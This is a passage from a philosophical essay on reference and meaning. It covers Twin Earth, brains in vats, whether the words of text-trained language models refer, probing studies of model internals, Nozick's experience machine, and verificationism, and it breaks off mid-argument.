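The speakers' intentions explain why "Gödel" refers to the man at the start of the chain and not to the last teacher or textbook that mentioned him. But an intention to refer to the same thing as someone else is already about something, so the account explains how words refer by relying on thoughts that refer. It doesn't help explain what a frog's visual signal refers to. The chain can also fail to preserve reference. Gareth Evans pointed out that "Madagascar" was once a name for part of the African mainland. Europeans who meant to use it in the same way began applying it to the island, which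 it now refers to.

Hilary Putnam gave a similar account of words for natural kinds in "The Meaning of 'Meaning'" (1975). He imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid in its rivers and taps is a different compound, XYZ, instead of H₂O. XYZ looks and tastes like water and quenches thirst. In 1750, before anyone knew the chemistry, a person on Earth and their double on Twin Earth could have had the same experiences and said the same things about what they called "water". But Putnam held that the word referred to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth. People on Earth used "water" for whatever had the same underlying nature as the liquid around them, though they did not know what that nature was.

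Putnam added that speakers rely on one another. He couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still referred to elms, because other English speakers could tell them apart.

A defender of descriptions can accept Putnam's verdict on Twin Earth. If "water" means "the drinkable liquid that fills the rivers *around here*", the description picks out different liquids on the two planets. But what "around here" refers to depends on where the speaker is, so something besides the description helps fix the reference.

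Putnam's account raises a version of the frog's problem. A person who points at a glass and says "water" is also pointing at a liquid, at something transparent and at a collection of hydrogen and oxygen atoms. Michael Devitt and Kim Sterelny called this the *qua* problem, because we have to explain whether the speaker names the sample *qua* (as) water or *qua* liquid. The speaker's other thoughts may determine which, but then we have to explain how those thoughts refer.

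### The brain in a vat

In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), Putnam applied the same ideas to an old sceptical worry. In his scenario, a brain floats in a vat of nutrients while a computer sends it signals like those an ordinary brain receives from the senses, and adjusts them when the brain tries to move. It seems to the brain that it is a person walking around in the world. Putnam adds that every thinking creature has always been such a brain and that the machinery came about by chance, so no one outside the vats ever taught the brains any words.

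It seems that we might be in this situation and never find out. Putnam argued that the supposition refutes itself:

1. To think about vats, a mind needs a suitable connection with vats. It might have seen some, learned the word from people who have, or be able to describe them with other words that are suitably connected to things.
2. A brain that has always been in a vat has no such connection. What leads it to use the word "vat" is a pattern of activity in the computer, not a vat.
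3. So its word "vat" doesn't refer to vats. At most it refers to vats in the simulation, or to the parts of the program that produce them.
4. So when the brain thinks "I am a brain in a vat", it isn't thinking that it is a brain in a vat. At most it is thinking that it is a brain in a simulated vat, which is false.
5. When someone who is not in a vat thinks "I am a brain in a vat", that is false too.
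6. So nobody who has always been in a vat, and nobody outside one, can think these words truly.

A real vat keeps the brain alive, so the second step cannot mean that the brain has no causal contact with vats. Putnam means that this contact is unconnected to the brain's use of the word "vat", which would be the same if the brain floated in a bucket.

### What the argument leaves open

Suppose scientists removed someone's brain last night and put it in a vat. That person learned the word "vat" from other people and has seen real vats, so their word still refers to real vats, and they are right when they think "I am a brain in a vat". Putnam's argument covers only brains that have always, or almost always, been in vats. A sceptic can still ask how anyone knows that their own brain was not put in a vat yesterday.

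Reference by description weakens even the argument's main case. Chalmers's pure thinker could think about "the thing causing this thought" without ever having sensed anything. A brain in a vat could likewise suppose that its experiences come from a machine, if it can think about causes and about one thing acting on another according to rules. It might not be able to think of the machine as a *vat*, but its hypothesis would be close to the sceptic's, and it would be true. To avoid this result, Putnam would have to say that the brain's word "cause" also refers only to something in the simulation. That is hard to accept, because the machine really does cause the brain's experiences.

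A third difficulty is that the six steps show only that the *sentence* "I am a brain in a vat" is false when someone thinks it. To conclude that I am not a brain in a vat, I must also know that my word "vat" refers to vats. Anthony Brueckner objected in 1986 that this seems to assume I already know I am not speaking the brain's language. In 1992 Crispin Wright defended a shorter argument. In my language, "vat" refers to vats. In the language of a brain that has always been in a vat, it does not. So I am not such a brain. The first premise seems safe, since anyone who understands a word that refers to something can say the same about it.

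If Wright's argument works, we can discover a particular fact about our surroundings by thinking about our own words. Rationalists have seldom claimed such knowledge, so it is reasonable to suspect the argument. The same reasoning would let someone prove that water exists, or at least once did, from the fact that they have thoughts about it. Thomas Nagel argued that if Putnam is right, we may be unable even to think the truth about what we are, which is a form of scepticism rather than an escape from it.

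Putnam's claim about reference is therefore more secure than the reassurance against skepticism that people have taken from it. Life in a vat would limit what one could think about. But even if a brain in a vat couldn't describe its situation in our words, we might still be in a situation that we can't describe.

Millikan's and Neander's theories limit reference differently, by basing content on inherited functions. Suppose scientists raise the brain of an ordinary human embryo in a vat and connect it to a simulation. Its visual system inherits functions from ancestors who saw real objects. On Neander's theory, its inborn visual states could be about real edges and movements, so the simulation would constantly cause it to misperceive. The chicks that Wood raised among virtual objects were partly in this situation. Putnam's brains came about by accident, so they are more like Swampman. Their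 inborn states would have no functions and therefore no content.

### Chalmers on the world of the vat

In "The Matrix as Metaphysics" (2003), Chalmers argues that a brain that has always been in a vat is right about most things, though most people assume it is wrong about almost everything. Suppose it believes that it has hands and that there is a tree outside. By Putnam's reasoning, its words "hand" and "tree" refer to what has caused it to use them, which is something in the computer that simulates its world. In that simulation it does have hands and there is a tree outside, so both beliefs are true.

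Chalmers compares the hypothesis that we are brains in vats, connected to a simulation, to a theory about what lies beneath physics. If the hypothesis is true, then particles are made of computation. Beings or processes outside space and time as we know them produced the physical world, and our minds are outside it too. This would be surprising, but discovering that atoms are mostly empty space did not show that tables aren't real. Similarly, Chalmers thinks, discovering that tables are made of bits would not show that we had been wrong about them.

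His conclusion applies only to some vats. A brain that was put in a vat yesterday still uses "tree" for ordinary trees, so its belief that there is a tree in front of it is false. If the computer simulates other people's behaviour without giving them minds, the brain is wrong to believe that it has friends who love it. If the simulation started five minutes ago, the brain's beliefs about the distant past are false.

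A brain in a vat may believe it is outdoors in the sun when it is in a dark basement. Chalmers would answer that the brain's word "outdoors" refers to a place in the simulation, and in that sense it is outdoors. This answer is more convincing for trees than for space. Someone who thinks we directly grasp what distance is like will say that nothing in the computer is three metres from anything else in the way the brain supposes. Chalmers replies that distance is whatever plays a certain role in causing our experiences and governing how things interact, and that something in the computer plays that role.

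This reply must also answer Newman's objection. If the simulation had to match only the pattern of relations in an ordinary world, any large enough collection of things would match it, so a big enough heap of sand would make the brain's beliefs true. Chalmers also requires the computer's parts to cause changes in one another, and to cause the brain's experiences, in the right pattern. His account then plausibly describes a brain that has only ever known the simulation. The brain would correctly believe that it has hands, and would be wrong only if it also believed that its physics describes the most basic level of reality.

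## Whether the words of a text-trained language model refer

Unlike a brain in a vat, which receives signals that imitate sight and touch, a language model trained on text alone receives only strings of characters, although people who could see and touch things wrote most of them. If such a model prints "water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain", "water" may refer to the liquid or may only appear to.

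Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, illustrate the difference between words that refer and marks that only look like words. Ants at a picnic happen to leave a trail in the sand that looks like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and a logic student called Luke texts someone the same sentence. Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, since it was Gödel who proved the theorem, while the ants have said nothing about anyone. A model's output could be like the ants' trail or like Luke's message. They ask only whether the model's words refer, and leave aside whether the model itself refers to anything, as Luke does.

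*Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2022 survey of language-processing researchers in which about half agreed that a model trained on text alone could understand language in some non-trivial sense. Philosophers and AI researchers also spoke on both sides of the NYU Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness' public debate *Do Language Models Need Sensory Grounding for Meaning and Understanding?* Yann LeCun, Brenden Lake and Jacob Browning argued that they do, and David Chalmers, Ellie Pavlick and Gary Lupyan argued that they don't.

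### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

The problem is older than language models. Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. Each definition leads only to more words they don't understand. An adult who speaks another language might eventually manage it by using what they already know about languages and the world, as cryptologists have done to decipher ancient scripts. Harnad thought it would be impossible for someone with no first language.

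The symbol grounding problem is to explain how symbols could mean something to the system that uses them. The words in a book have meaning only because of what is in readers' heads. Harnad thought the same was true of the symbols in the AI programs of his day, which followed explicit rules that depended only on the symbols' shapes. Defenders of those programs replied that the programs only needed to be connected to the world in the right way. Harnad answered that this connection is most of what needs explaining, because if every word in a dictionary were connected to the world that way, we would hardly need the definitions.

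In his own proposal, a system starts by forming copies of the patterns that horses cast on its sensors, which it uses to compare horses. From these copies it extracts the features that distinguish horses from anything it might confuse with them, which a neural network could learn to do. The name "horse" then attaches to the detector for these features, and the system can combine grounded names into descriptions. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes could learn from words alone that a zebra is a striped horse, and then recognise the first zebra they saw.

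A text-trained model has no detector for water, so it fails at the first step. But a detector alone would not settle what "water" refers to. On Putnam's Twin Earth, where the liquid in the rivers is XYZ, a detector built on Earth would respond to XYZ just as it does to H₂O.

### The octopus on the cable

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied Harnad's problem to language models in 2020. In their thought experiment, two people stranded on separate islands write to each other through an underwater cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it learns which messages tend to follow which and eventually starts answering one islander in the other's place.

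Bender and Koller call the observable side of language form, which includes marks on paper, bytes and movements of the mouth. They define meaning as a relation between form and something outside language, especially what a speaker intends to communicate. The octopus in their thought experiment receives only form. They grant that this would be enough for small talk, but think the octopus would fail if an islander wrote that a bear was attacking and asked how to fight it off. The octopus has never encountered the things the words stand for, so it cannot work out what would help, and it has seen no earlier exchange with a reply it could imitate.

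The octopus in Bender and Koller's thought experiment could not pick out a coconut from other objects. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, explain that its skill with words would not help, because it knows how "coconut" occurs with other words but doesn't know what any of those words refer to either. Bender and Koller concluded that a system trained on form alone cannot learn meaning, however large it becomes.

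The bear example has become a poor test of language models, because the octopus had only two people's messages to learn from, while a model has read thousands of accounts of dangerous animals. Current models give sensible advice about emergencies, though one can still argue that the advice comes from people who have met bears. The coconut example is a better test, because a model that accepts only text cannot be given a coconut or a picture of one.

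But failing the coconut test doesn't show that the octopus's word "coconut" refers to nothing. Putnam couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still referred to elms. Mandelkern and Linzen point out that Bender and Koller were mainly asking whether a system could *learn* the relation between words and things. A system's words might refer to things even if the system never learned that relation.

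### Meaning as a role among concepts

Piantadosi and Hill deny that meaning depends on reference. "Aphid-sized accordion" has a meaning although none exist, and so does "perpetual motion machine," although none could exist. Even the meaning of "postage stamp," they argue, depends less on the objects than one might expect. A country could make its stamps out of glass or replace them with barcodes, and intelligent ants might use pheromones. Nobody has thought of every possible stamp, but all of them would be things that someone pays for and attaches to a letter to have it delivered.

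According to conceptual role theory, a concept gets its meaning from its relations to other concepts. The equation *f = ma* relates force, mass and acceleration without defining any of them separately, and people can think about it without knowing much about what mass ultimately is. Text can carry such relations because the people who wrote it had thoughts organised that way. Piantadosi and Hill compare learning from text to working out a theory of gravity from the Moon's movements, which gravity causes. They also cite a 1980 mathematical result showing that one can sometimes reconstruct the shape of a motion in several dimensions from measurements of only one, by plotting each measurement against the ones shortly before it.

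There is a good argument that "water" has some meaning in a text-trained model. The model relates the word to rain, thirst, ice and hydrogen. Piantadosi and Hill note that people used "water" meaningfully before they knew its chemistry, and that discovering it is H₂O enriched a concept they already had. A model that has never seen or felt water may likewise have an incomplete concept of it rather than none.

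The argument is weaker for reference. Piantadosi and Hill write that the right relations among concepts allow one to determine what a word refers to. But "water" had the same relations to rain and thirst on Earth and Twin Earth, and it referred to different liquids. Newman's objection to Russell also applies, since a pattern of relations alone fits any large enough collection of things. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) points out that even a theory that explains meaning by inference needs some interaction with the world, such as someone pointing and saying "this is a cat". Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as an optional part of a concept's role, important for some words and irrelevant to others. It is important for "water", and their theory does not explain how a model could acquire that reference from text.

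### Inherited reference

Mandelkern and Linzen look for the connection between a model's words and the world in the history of the text it was trained on. In their example, Luke has heard of Peano only from one sentence, which says that Peano proved in 1931 that arithmetic is incomplete. As in Kripke's case of Gödel and Schmidt, Luke's only substantial belief about Peano is false and fits someone else, but the name still refers to Peano through the community that Luke learned it from. If the reference of Luke's word does not depend on beliefs, experience or the ability to recognise Peano, a model's lack of them does not show that its words fail to refer.

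They argue that a model receives "strings of text with natural histories", even though it has no access to those histories. This view gives the right result for "water". Writers on Earth learned the word from people who drank and washed in H₂O, so a model trained on their writing would use it for H₂O. A model trained on Twin Earth would use it for XYZ, even if its training text were identical.

This works only if a model belongs to the community in the relevant sense. Mandelkern and Linzen offer as evidence that models use language in ordinary ways, but they do not claim that this proves membership. One could also require members to draw appropriate inferences, for example from "this is an elm" to "this is a tree", but models are best at connections between words. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that a model may belong to many communities at once, which could leave the reference of some words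 indeterminate. "Football" in a model trained on British and American text might be an example.

The objection that models lack the right intentions is harder to answer. Mandelkern and Linzen reject the demand that a speaker intend to refer to whatever fits their beliefs, because Luke would fail it. But Kripke's own account included a weaker condition, that speakers intend to use a name as the people they learned it from did, even if they know nothing about the thing named. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues from this condition that inherited reference for models does not follow directly from Kripke's view.

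A person's intention determines whether they are continuing an old use of a word or starting a new one. Someone who hears of Peano and gives the name to their cat got the word from the same source as Luke, but now uses it for the cat. Training might keep a model to the established use without an intention, because it adjusts the model towards a writer's usage whenever the model's prediction differs from what the writer wrote. A critic will reply that this makes reference too easy, since a program that only copied sentences would also conform to established usage. The dispute is then about whether an intention is part of what reference is, or one way of keeping a word's use stable.

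Steffen Koch gives a more strictly Kripkean version of the argument. According to Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, Koch argues that models can inherit reference from their training text, at least for proper names and some related terms.

### A pure thinker that can talk

Chalmers reaches a similar conclusion about thoughts as well as words. He imagines giving his pure thinker the ability to understand and produce language. This "pure thinker/talker" receives sentences through a digital channel but still has no sight, hearing or touch.

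The pure thinker could only describe water, but the thinker/talker can learn the word "water" from people who have used it for the liquid, and so think about water itself, as many of us think about people we know only from newspapers. It could also learn scientific laws from testimony. If someone said "That person is hungry", it could reply about the same person, although it could not pick anyone out by looking. Two physically identical thinker/talkers, one on Earth and one on Twin Earth, would think about different liquids when they used the word "water". Like the pure thinker, a thinker/talker would only partly understand words such as "wet" and "swimming", and perhaps words for space.

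The thinker/talker is better placed to refer than Putnam's brains in vats. A chain of speakers connects almost every word a language model uses to things in the world, while the brains had no such chain connecting their word "vat" to vats. Chalmers's argument assumes a being that can think, and he does not claim that language models can. If he is right, their lack of senses is no reason to deny that they can think about water, though there may be other reasons.

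### The vector grounding problem

Language models don't manipulate symbols by explicit rules, as the programs Harnad criticised did. They compute with vectors. To predict the next word, a model turns the preceding text into a vector **h** and compares it with a vector **v** for each word in its vocabulary:

P(word) = exp(**h** · **v**) / Σ exp(**h** · **v**′),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose that after "Fish live in" the only candidates are "water", with a score **h** · **v** of 5, and "sand", with a score of 2. The model then gives "water" a probability of about 0.95. During training, the numbers shift to make whichever word the writer used more probable. Coelho Mollo and Millière's *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) asks how vectors produced in this way could be about anything outside the text.

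Part of the difficulty is that people use "grounding" to mean several things. The table gives Rhee's summary of the five kinds that Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish, with examples added.

| Kind of grounding | What it connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | A representation and a thing in the world | "Water" and the liquid |
| Sensorimotor | A representation and perception or movement | "Water" and how it feels to swim |
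| Relational | Words and other words | "Water" and "ice" |
| Communicative | The people in a conversation | Both take "the water" to mean the glass on the table |
| Epistemic | Words and stored knowledge | "Water" and a record of its boiling point |

Only referential grounding explains what a vector is about. Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that it doesn't require sensorimotor grounding, and that relations between words can't provide it by themselves. They set two conditions for it, drawn from theories that base content on function, such as those about the frog's visual signal. An internal state must carry information about something in the world, and it must have been selected because it carries that information.

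They argue that training on human feedback can meet the second condition. Developers typically show people two answers, A and B, and record which they prefer. A separate network learns to give each answer a score *r* that predicts these choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

People should prefer an answer with a score of 3 to one with a score of 1 about 88 per cent of the time. The developers then adjust the language model to produce higher-scoring answers. Text prediction rewards a model for matching what someone wrote, but a person who prefers the true answer about water judges it by a standard outside the text. If an internal state survives this training because it leads to true answers about water, its function is plausibly to carry information about water.

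The argument's weak point is that the people comparing answers seldom test claims such as water's boiling point themselves. They reward what they believe or what sounds convincing, so the state's function could be to track their approval, just as the frog's signal could be about a spot on its retina. How far the argument succeeds seems to depend on how often the truth affected which answer people chose. It probably did for boiling points and the capitals of countries, and less often for questions they could not check.

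Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue that text prediction alone can sometimes be enough for reference. In some limited domains, the best way to predict text may be to keep track of what the text is about. Researchers have looked inside models for states that do this.

### Finding a board inside a network

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour, so which moves are legal depends on the whole position. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves. They never told it the rules or showed it a board. Van Duijn and colleagues describe how researchers tested whether it represented one anyway:

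1. They fed the network games and recorded its internal vector after each move.
2. They trained a probe, a small separate program, to work out the state of each square from the vector.
3. They changed the vector so that the probe reported a different position, for example with one disc flipped.
4. They checked which moves the network then predicted.

The probe recovered the whole board, and after the change the network predicted moves that were legal in the edited position. Making the change and checking the predictions matter because a probe can find information that a network never uses.

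Li's probe was nonlinear, which left open the possibility that the probe had worked out the position for itself from some record of the moves. A linear probe can only add up the numbers in the vector with fixed weights, so it has much less scope to do this. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues found that a linear probe could read the board if it classed discs as "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move, instead of black or white. The reason is simple. Let *m* be +1 for a disc belonging to the player about to move and −1 for an opponent's disc, and let *t* be +1 when it is black's turn and −1 when it is white's. The colour of the disc is then

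c = m × t,

with +1 for black. A probe that can only add cannot calculate this product, so it could miss a board that the network represented perfectly well in terms of *m*.

These experiments are good evidence that predicting sequences can produce an internal model of what produces them, but weaker evidence of reference. The network receives each square as an arbitrary symbol chosen by the researchers. If they rotated the board and relabelled the squares to match, the network's predictions would be just as accurate. A state with the structure of an Othello position could therefore stand for anything else with that structure, unless the history of the moves or the function of the state determines what it stands for.

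Place names come closer to ordinary reference. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found in 2024 that a linear probe could estimate the coordinates of cities and landmarks from vectors in Llama-2, a language model from Meta, and the dates of historical figures and events as well. For latitude, such a probe has the form

latitude ≈ **w** · **h** + b,

with weights **w** and a constant *b* fitted to places whose location the researchers know. The information came from people who had travelled to those places or made maps of them, so these states plausibly carry information about real cities, as Coelho Mollo and Millière's first condition requires. Whether they exist to track cities or only to predict what people write about cities is the distality problem again. If every atlas misplaced a town, the model would misplace it too, but so would most people who have never been there.

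### Maps with impossible streets

Later experiments showed that a network can predict accurately even when its internal model is muddled. Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained networks on taxi rides in Manhattan until the networks could predict the next turn almost perfectly. Performance collapsed when the researchers forced valid but unlikely detours. The street map they reconstructed from the predictions also contained impossible streets and flyovers. In 2025 Vafa's group found that models trained on planetary orbits predicted the paths well, but the force laws implicit in their predictions, unlike Newton's, did not carry over to new problems.

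The training data explain part of the difference from Othello. In Vafa's tests, a network trained on random Othello games had a coherent model of the game, while one trained on human championship games did not. Random players reach a wide range of positions, while experts reach only a small share of the possible ones. Van Duijn and colleagues conclude that models trained on what people write tend to have a collection of incomplete, partly inconsistent models of the world rather than a single complete one.

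Language models have shown similar gaps in their use of words. Models trained on "A is B" often failed to infer "B is A", and could name a celebrity's parent but not the celebrity when given the parent. They had no such difficulty when the facts were in the prompt. In one test, GPT-4, a model from 2023, decoded a simple cipher correctly 51 per cent of the time when the answer was a likely sentence, but only 13 per cent when it was an unlikely one. Later models that reason step by step do much better, though the probability of the answer still affects them. Other models could define an ABAB rhyme scheme but then failed to produce one.

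These failures count more heavily against some of the replies to Bender and Koller than against others. If the meaning of "water" consists in its relations to other concepts, a model that relates those concepts inconsistently has a defective meaning for the word. But if reference comes from the word's history, the failures show only that the model is sometimes wrong about water, and its word still refers to water.

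### Solved or circumvented

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, accept that models draw on human meanings but deny that this solves Harnad's problem. They use category theory, a branch of mathematics that represents processes as arrows between collections of things, to compare two routes from a question to claims about the world. On the human route, a person consults texts and interprets them. On the other, a person prompts a trained model and interprets the string it produces.

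For a person in situation *h*, let P_human(h) be the claims that an ideally well-informed reader could draw from reliable texts, and P_AI(h) the claims the person draws from the model's output. The output is sound if

P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h),

meaning that every claim on the left is also on the right. Floridi and colleagues define a hallucination as any claim for which this fails. Suppose someone in London and someone in La Paz, 3,600 metres up in the Andes, both ask a model at what temperature their water will boil. "About 100 °C" is sound in London, but a hallucination in La Paz, where the answer is about 88 °C. If the prompts are the same, the model can be sure of giving a sound answer only by keeping to what is in both sets of claims, for example that water boils at a lower temperature the higher one is.

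The diagram also has an arrow directly from people to the world, which represents experience. The model's route has no equivalent. Floridi and colleagues conclude that models circumvent the grounding problem by using content that people have already grounded.

This is a good description of how models depend on people, but the mathematics doesn't establish that the models' words fail to refer. The last arrow on the model's route is the user's interpretation, so the framework assumes from the start that a string makes a claim only once someone interprets it. Mandelkern and Linzen dispute that assumption. Like the model, Luke has no direct experience of Peano and depends on other people's use of the name, but no one would say that his message refers to Peano only when a reader interprets it.

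Rhee accepts that models inherit reference from human language, but thinks a chain of past uses cannot explain how a model uses a word appropriately in different contexts. He proposes that an expression has a referential profile, a structured set of descriptions, memories, perceptions, inferences and social uses that together direct it to something. Models have no memories of swimming to associate with "water", but training turns the traces that people's profiles leave in text into relations among vectors. The model's computation selects different parts of the profile in different contexts, as "water" needs different associations in a chemistry lesson and in a dispute over territorial waters. Rhee cites internal features that respond to particular entities as indirect evidence, and concludes that models may have a derivative form of reference that differs from human reference.

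Profiles seem better at explaining how a model stays on topic than at explaining what its words refer to. Luke's profile of Peano contains one false description, and it would direct him to Gödel. People on Earth and Twin Earth in 1750 had matching profiles for "water", though the word referred to a different substance on each planet. In both cases the word's history has to settle what it refers to, as Rhee's own account of inheritance allows.

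### What images and tools change

Many current models also accept images, and can act by running programs or controlling devices. A model that receives photographs can pick out a coconut, which the octopus could not do. Its word "water" is then connected to the liquid both through other people's writing and through light that fell on a camera. This comes close to Harnad's proposal, since training on images produces detectors for the things that words name.

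Even when a model processes pictures, it is still unclear what its states refer to. A state that responds to pictures of water could be about the liquid or about a pattern of pixels. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that images and a body are neither necessary nor sufficient for referential grounding. Chalmers questions why only an image model should have sensory concepts, when a powerful text model can process a written encoding of an image about as well as the image model processes the file. He tentatively suggests that the text model's processing of such encodings may count as a kind of sensing.

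Tools give a model feedback on its own actions, which neither books nor photographs provide. If a model deletes a file and then cannot open it, that result depends on what happened to the file, regardless of what anyone has written about deletion. Van Duijn and colleagues think this weakens the premise of the octopus argument, because the octopus could only listen. They add that the feedback mostly reaches the model as more text in its prompt, and changes its weights only if developers use records of these interactions for further training. They know of no study that has tested whether acting through tools changes how a model represents the things its words name.

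## Caring about what one will never observe

A parent who buys life insurance wants the children to have money after the parent dies. People hope that a friend they have lost touch with is doing well, though they may never find out. These seem to be desires about the world, not about their own future experiences. Some philosophers nevertheless hold that only experiences make a life go well or badly, and others have doubted that a claim means anything if nobody could ever check it.

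### The experience machine

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked. They would float in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains and seem to themselves to be writing a great novel or making a friend. In his 1989 version, people connect for life and forget having done so. Everyone else can connect too, so nobody has to stay behind to help others. These people have lived in the ordinary world, unlike a brain that has always been in a vat, so their wish to write a novel is about real novels.

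Nozick expected most readers to refuse to plug into the experience machine. He used the case against hedonism, the view that only pleasure and pain make a life good or bad for the person living it. According to *Experience Machine* (Bramble 2016), Nozick also thought that reflecting on the machine directly reveals that a connection with reality is part of a good life.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* treats the argument as an inference to the best explanation: most people care about reality for its own sake, and the best explanation is that reality is good for them. This inference is open to doubt, since most people also value wealth, perhaps only for what it buys. But whether people value anything beyond their own experience depends mainly on the premise that they care about reality for its own sake.

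Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, gave Nozick's original case to 79 students, and 66 of them (84 per cent) chose reality. About a third of those 66 did so because they rejected some part of the story, for example by worrying that the machine might break down. Others said they had responsibilities to other people.

### People who learn they are already connected

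Felipe De Brigard reversed the question in 2010. He asked students to imagine learning that their whole life so far had taken place in an experience machine, and that they could now leave. The Chronicle of Higher Education reports the results for three versions:

| What the students learned about their real life | Share who chose reality |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 54% |
| They are in a maximum-security prison | 13% |
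| They are a multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50% |

De Brigard concluded that people are attached to the life they know, whether or not it is real. Psychologists call this status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. In another version, he told students that their real life was nothing like the one they had experienced, and 59 per cent chose to stay connected. In *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) still defends the status quo explanation, adds risk aversion as a further explanation, and points to people who find meaning in virtual worlds such as Second Life.

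According to Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, each version had only 24 students, so the 13 per cent is three people and the difference between 54 and 50 per cent is one person. The Internet Encyclopedia cites the 13 per cent as the result for people who are already connected, but doesn't mention that their alternative was prison.

The results are also weaker evidence against Nozick than they appear. Status quo bias should make people want to stay in the machine, yet about half chose to give up everything they knew for a real life they had been told nothing about. The obvious explanation is that they were attracted to it because it was real.

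Weijers tried to remove the bias in both directions by having his students advise a stranger, Boris, who had spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and had enjoyed the machine far more. This time 55 per cent recommended the machine. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, objects that someone could value reality and still think a large gain in pleasure outweighs it. He told 81 people that Boris would be equally happy either way, and 73 of them recommended reality.

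Rowland did not let people answer that the two lives were equally good, which the Internet Encyclopedia considers a serious flaw. He replies that he asked them to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 said it made no difference. A further objection is that a choice between equally pleasant lives makes reality a free extra. Suppose someone is 95 per cent sure that reality adds nothing to a life, but thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that it adds an amount *v*. Choosing reality then has an expected gain of

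0.05 × v,

which is greater than zero, so even a fairly convinced hedonist should choose it. Rowland's result therefore shows that few people are certain that reality is worthless, but not how much they value it.

Relationships may be part of what people value. In 2018 Weijers reported that 42 per cent of 140 Americans thought it would be best for them to accept a place in a machine. He told another 101 that their family and friends had all accepted places in machines, and 68 per cent said they should accept too. Perhaps the first group was less willing because they wanted to stay with the actual people they loved rather than with convincing copies. But a hedonist could say that the second group expected to be lonely if they refused.

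Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven found clearer evidence in an experiment that replaced the machine with a pill. The pill would make people feel wonderful but leave them in the real world, and acceptance rose from 29 to 53 per cent. Part of the rise may be because a pill is less strange than a tank. Still, the result suggests that many people who refuse the machine object to losing contact with the world rather than to artificial pleasure.

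### What a hedonist can say

Critics of Nozick argue that these shifting answers undermine his inference. Weijers and Nicholls (2018) argue in *Freebie Problem* that changing the status quo changes people's choices too much for the best explanation to be that reality matters to them for its own sake. Matthew Silverstein argues instead that pleasure shapes all our desires, including the desire for reality. Contact with reality usually helps people get what they enjoy, so they come to want it and keep wanting it even in the rare case where a machine would give them more pleasure. This explanation is hard to test because a hedonist can attribute any unpleasant choice to an unconscious desire for pleasure.

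Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer suggest that, of two lives that feel exactly the same, people may prefer the real one for the moral reason that it helps others, even though it is no better for the person living it. This is a good defence of hedonism about well-being, but it requires accepting that people value things beyond their own experience, because a desire to help others is not a desire to have the experience of helping them. Researchers who want to isolate well-being have to set aside answers such as "I have responsibilities to others", but those answers are among the best evidence that people care about more than their own experiences.

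### A spaceship beyond the horizon

Someone in an experience machine could in principle disconnect and find out what had happened to their family. Yudkowsky gives an example where nobody who stays behind could ever find out. A ship sets off at almost the speed of light to found a colony in a distant group of galaxies. The universe is expanding, and a galaxy at distance *D* recedes from us at a speed

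v = HD,

where *H* is the rate of expansion. Cosmologists expect *H* to settle towards a constant value. Beyond a distance of *c*/*H*, where *c* is the speed of light, the gap between us and the ship will then grow faster than a signal can cross it. On current estimates this distance is about 17 billion light years. Once the ship has passed this horizon, nothing that happens on board can affect us again.

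Suppose one person says the colonists live happily after their ship crosses the horizon, and another says the ship vanishes there. Neither of them will ever observe anything that could show who is right. The logical empiricists judged a claim's meaning by the possible experiences that could test it. This view, verificationism, seems to imply that the two people are not really disagreeing.

In *Experience and Meaning* (1934), C. I. Lewis quotes an early statement of this view, that the claims of metaphysicians are "completely empty of meaning". A. J. Ayer made the view famous in *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936), where he dismissed as nonsense any claim about a reality beyond all possible experience.

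The observation only has to be possible. Moritz Schlick, who led the Vienna Circle, gave the example of mountains on the far side of the Moon, which no one had yet seen. The claim that they exist had meaning because people knew what they would see if they went there. Ayer borrowed the example. By this standard the claim about the colonists also has meaning, since anyone on board could check it. Yudkowsky's example of a meaningful claim that nobody can test is that particles in the centre of the Sun briefly formed a chocolate cake on 22 March 2003. A commenter in *Seq Rerun No Logical Positivist I* points out that even Ayer would not have called this meaningless.

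In 1936, Schlick discussed a case similar to that of the spaceship, Lewis's claim that the stars would continue in their courses if all minds disappeared. No one could watch this happen. Schlick answered that the claim means the movements of stars do not depend on living things, and astronomers have good evidence for that.

*This Territory Does Not Exist* (2020) defends a stricter version of verificationism, on which, with some caveats, beliefs are meaningless if they make no difference to what one expects to experience. On this view, once the ship has crossed the horizon, "the colonists are happy" and "the colonists are starving" do not differ in meaning for people on Earth. This makes it hard to explain why the people who equip the ship should pack enough food for the years after the crossing. A strict verificationist who answers that the passengers would notice the difference has gone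 back to Schlick's view.

Verificationists also had trouble stating their principle. Ayer first proposed that a sentence S is meaningful if S and some other premise together imply an observation that the premise alone does not. But for any S at all, we can choose this premise:

If S, then this paper is white.

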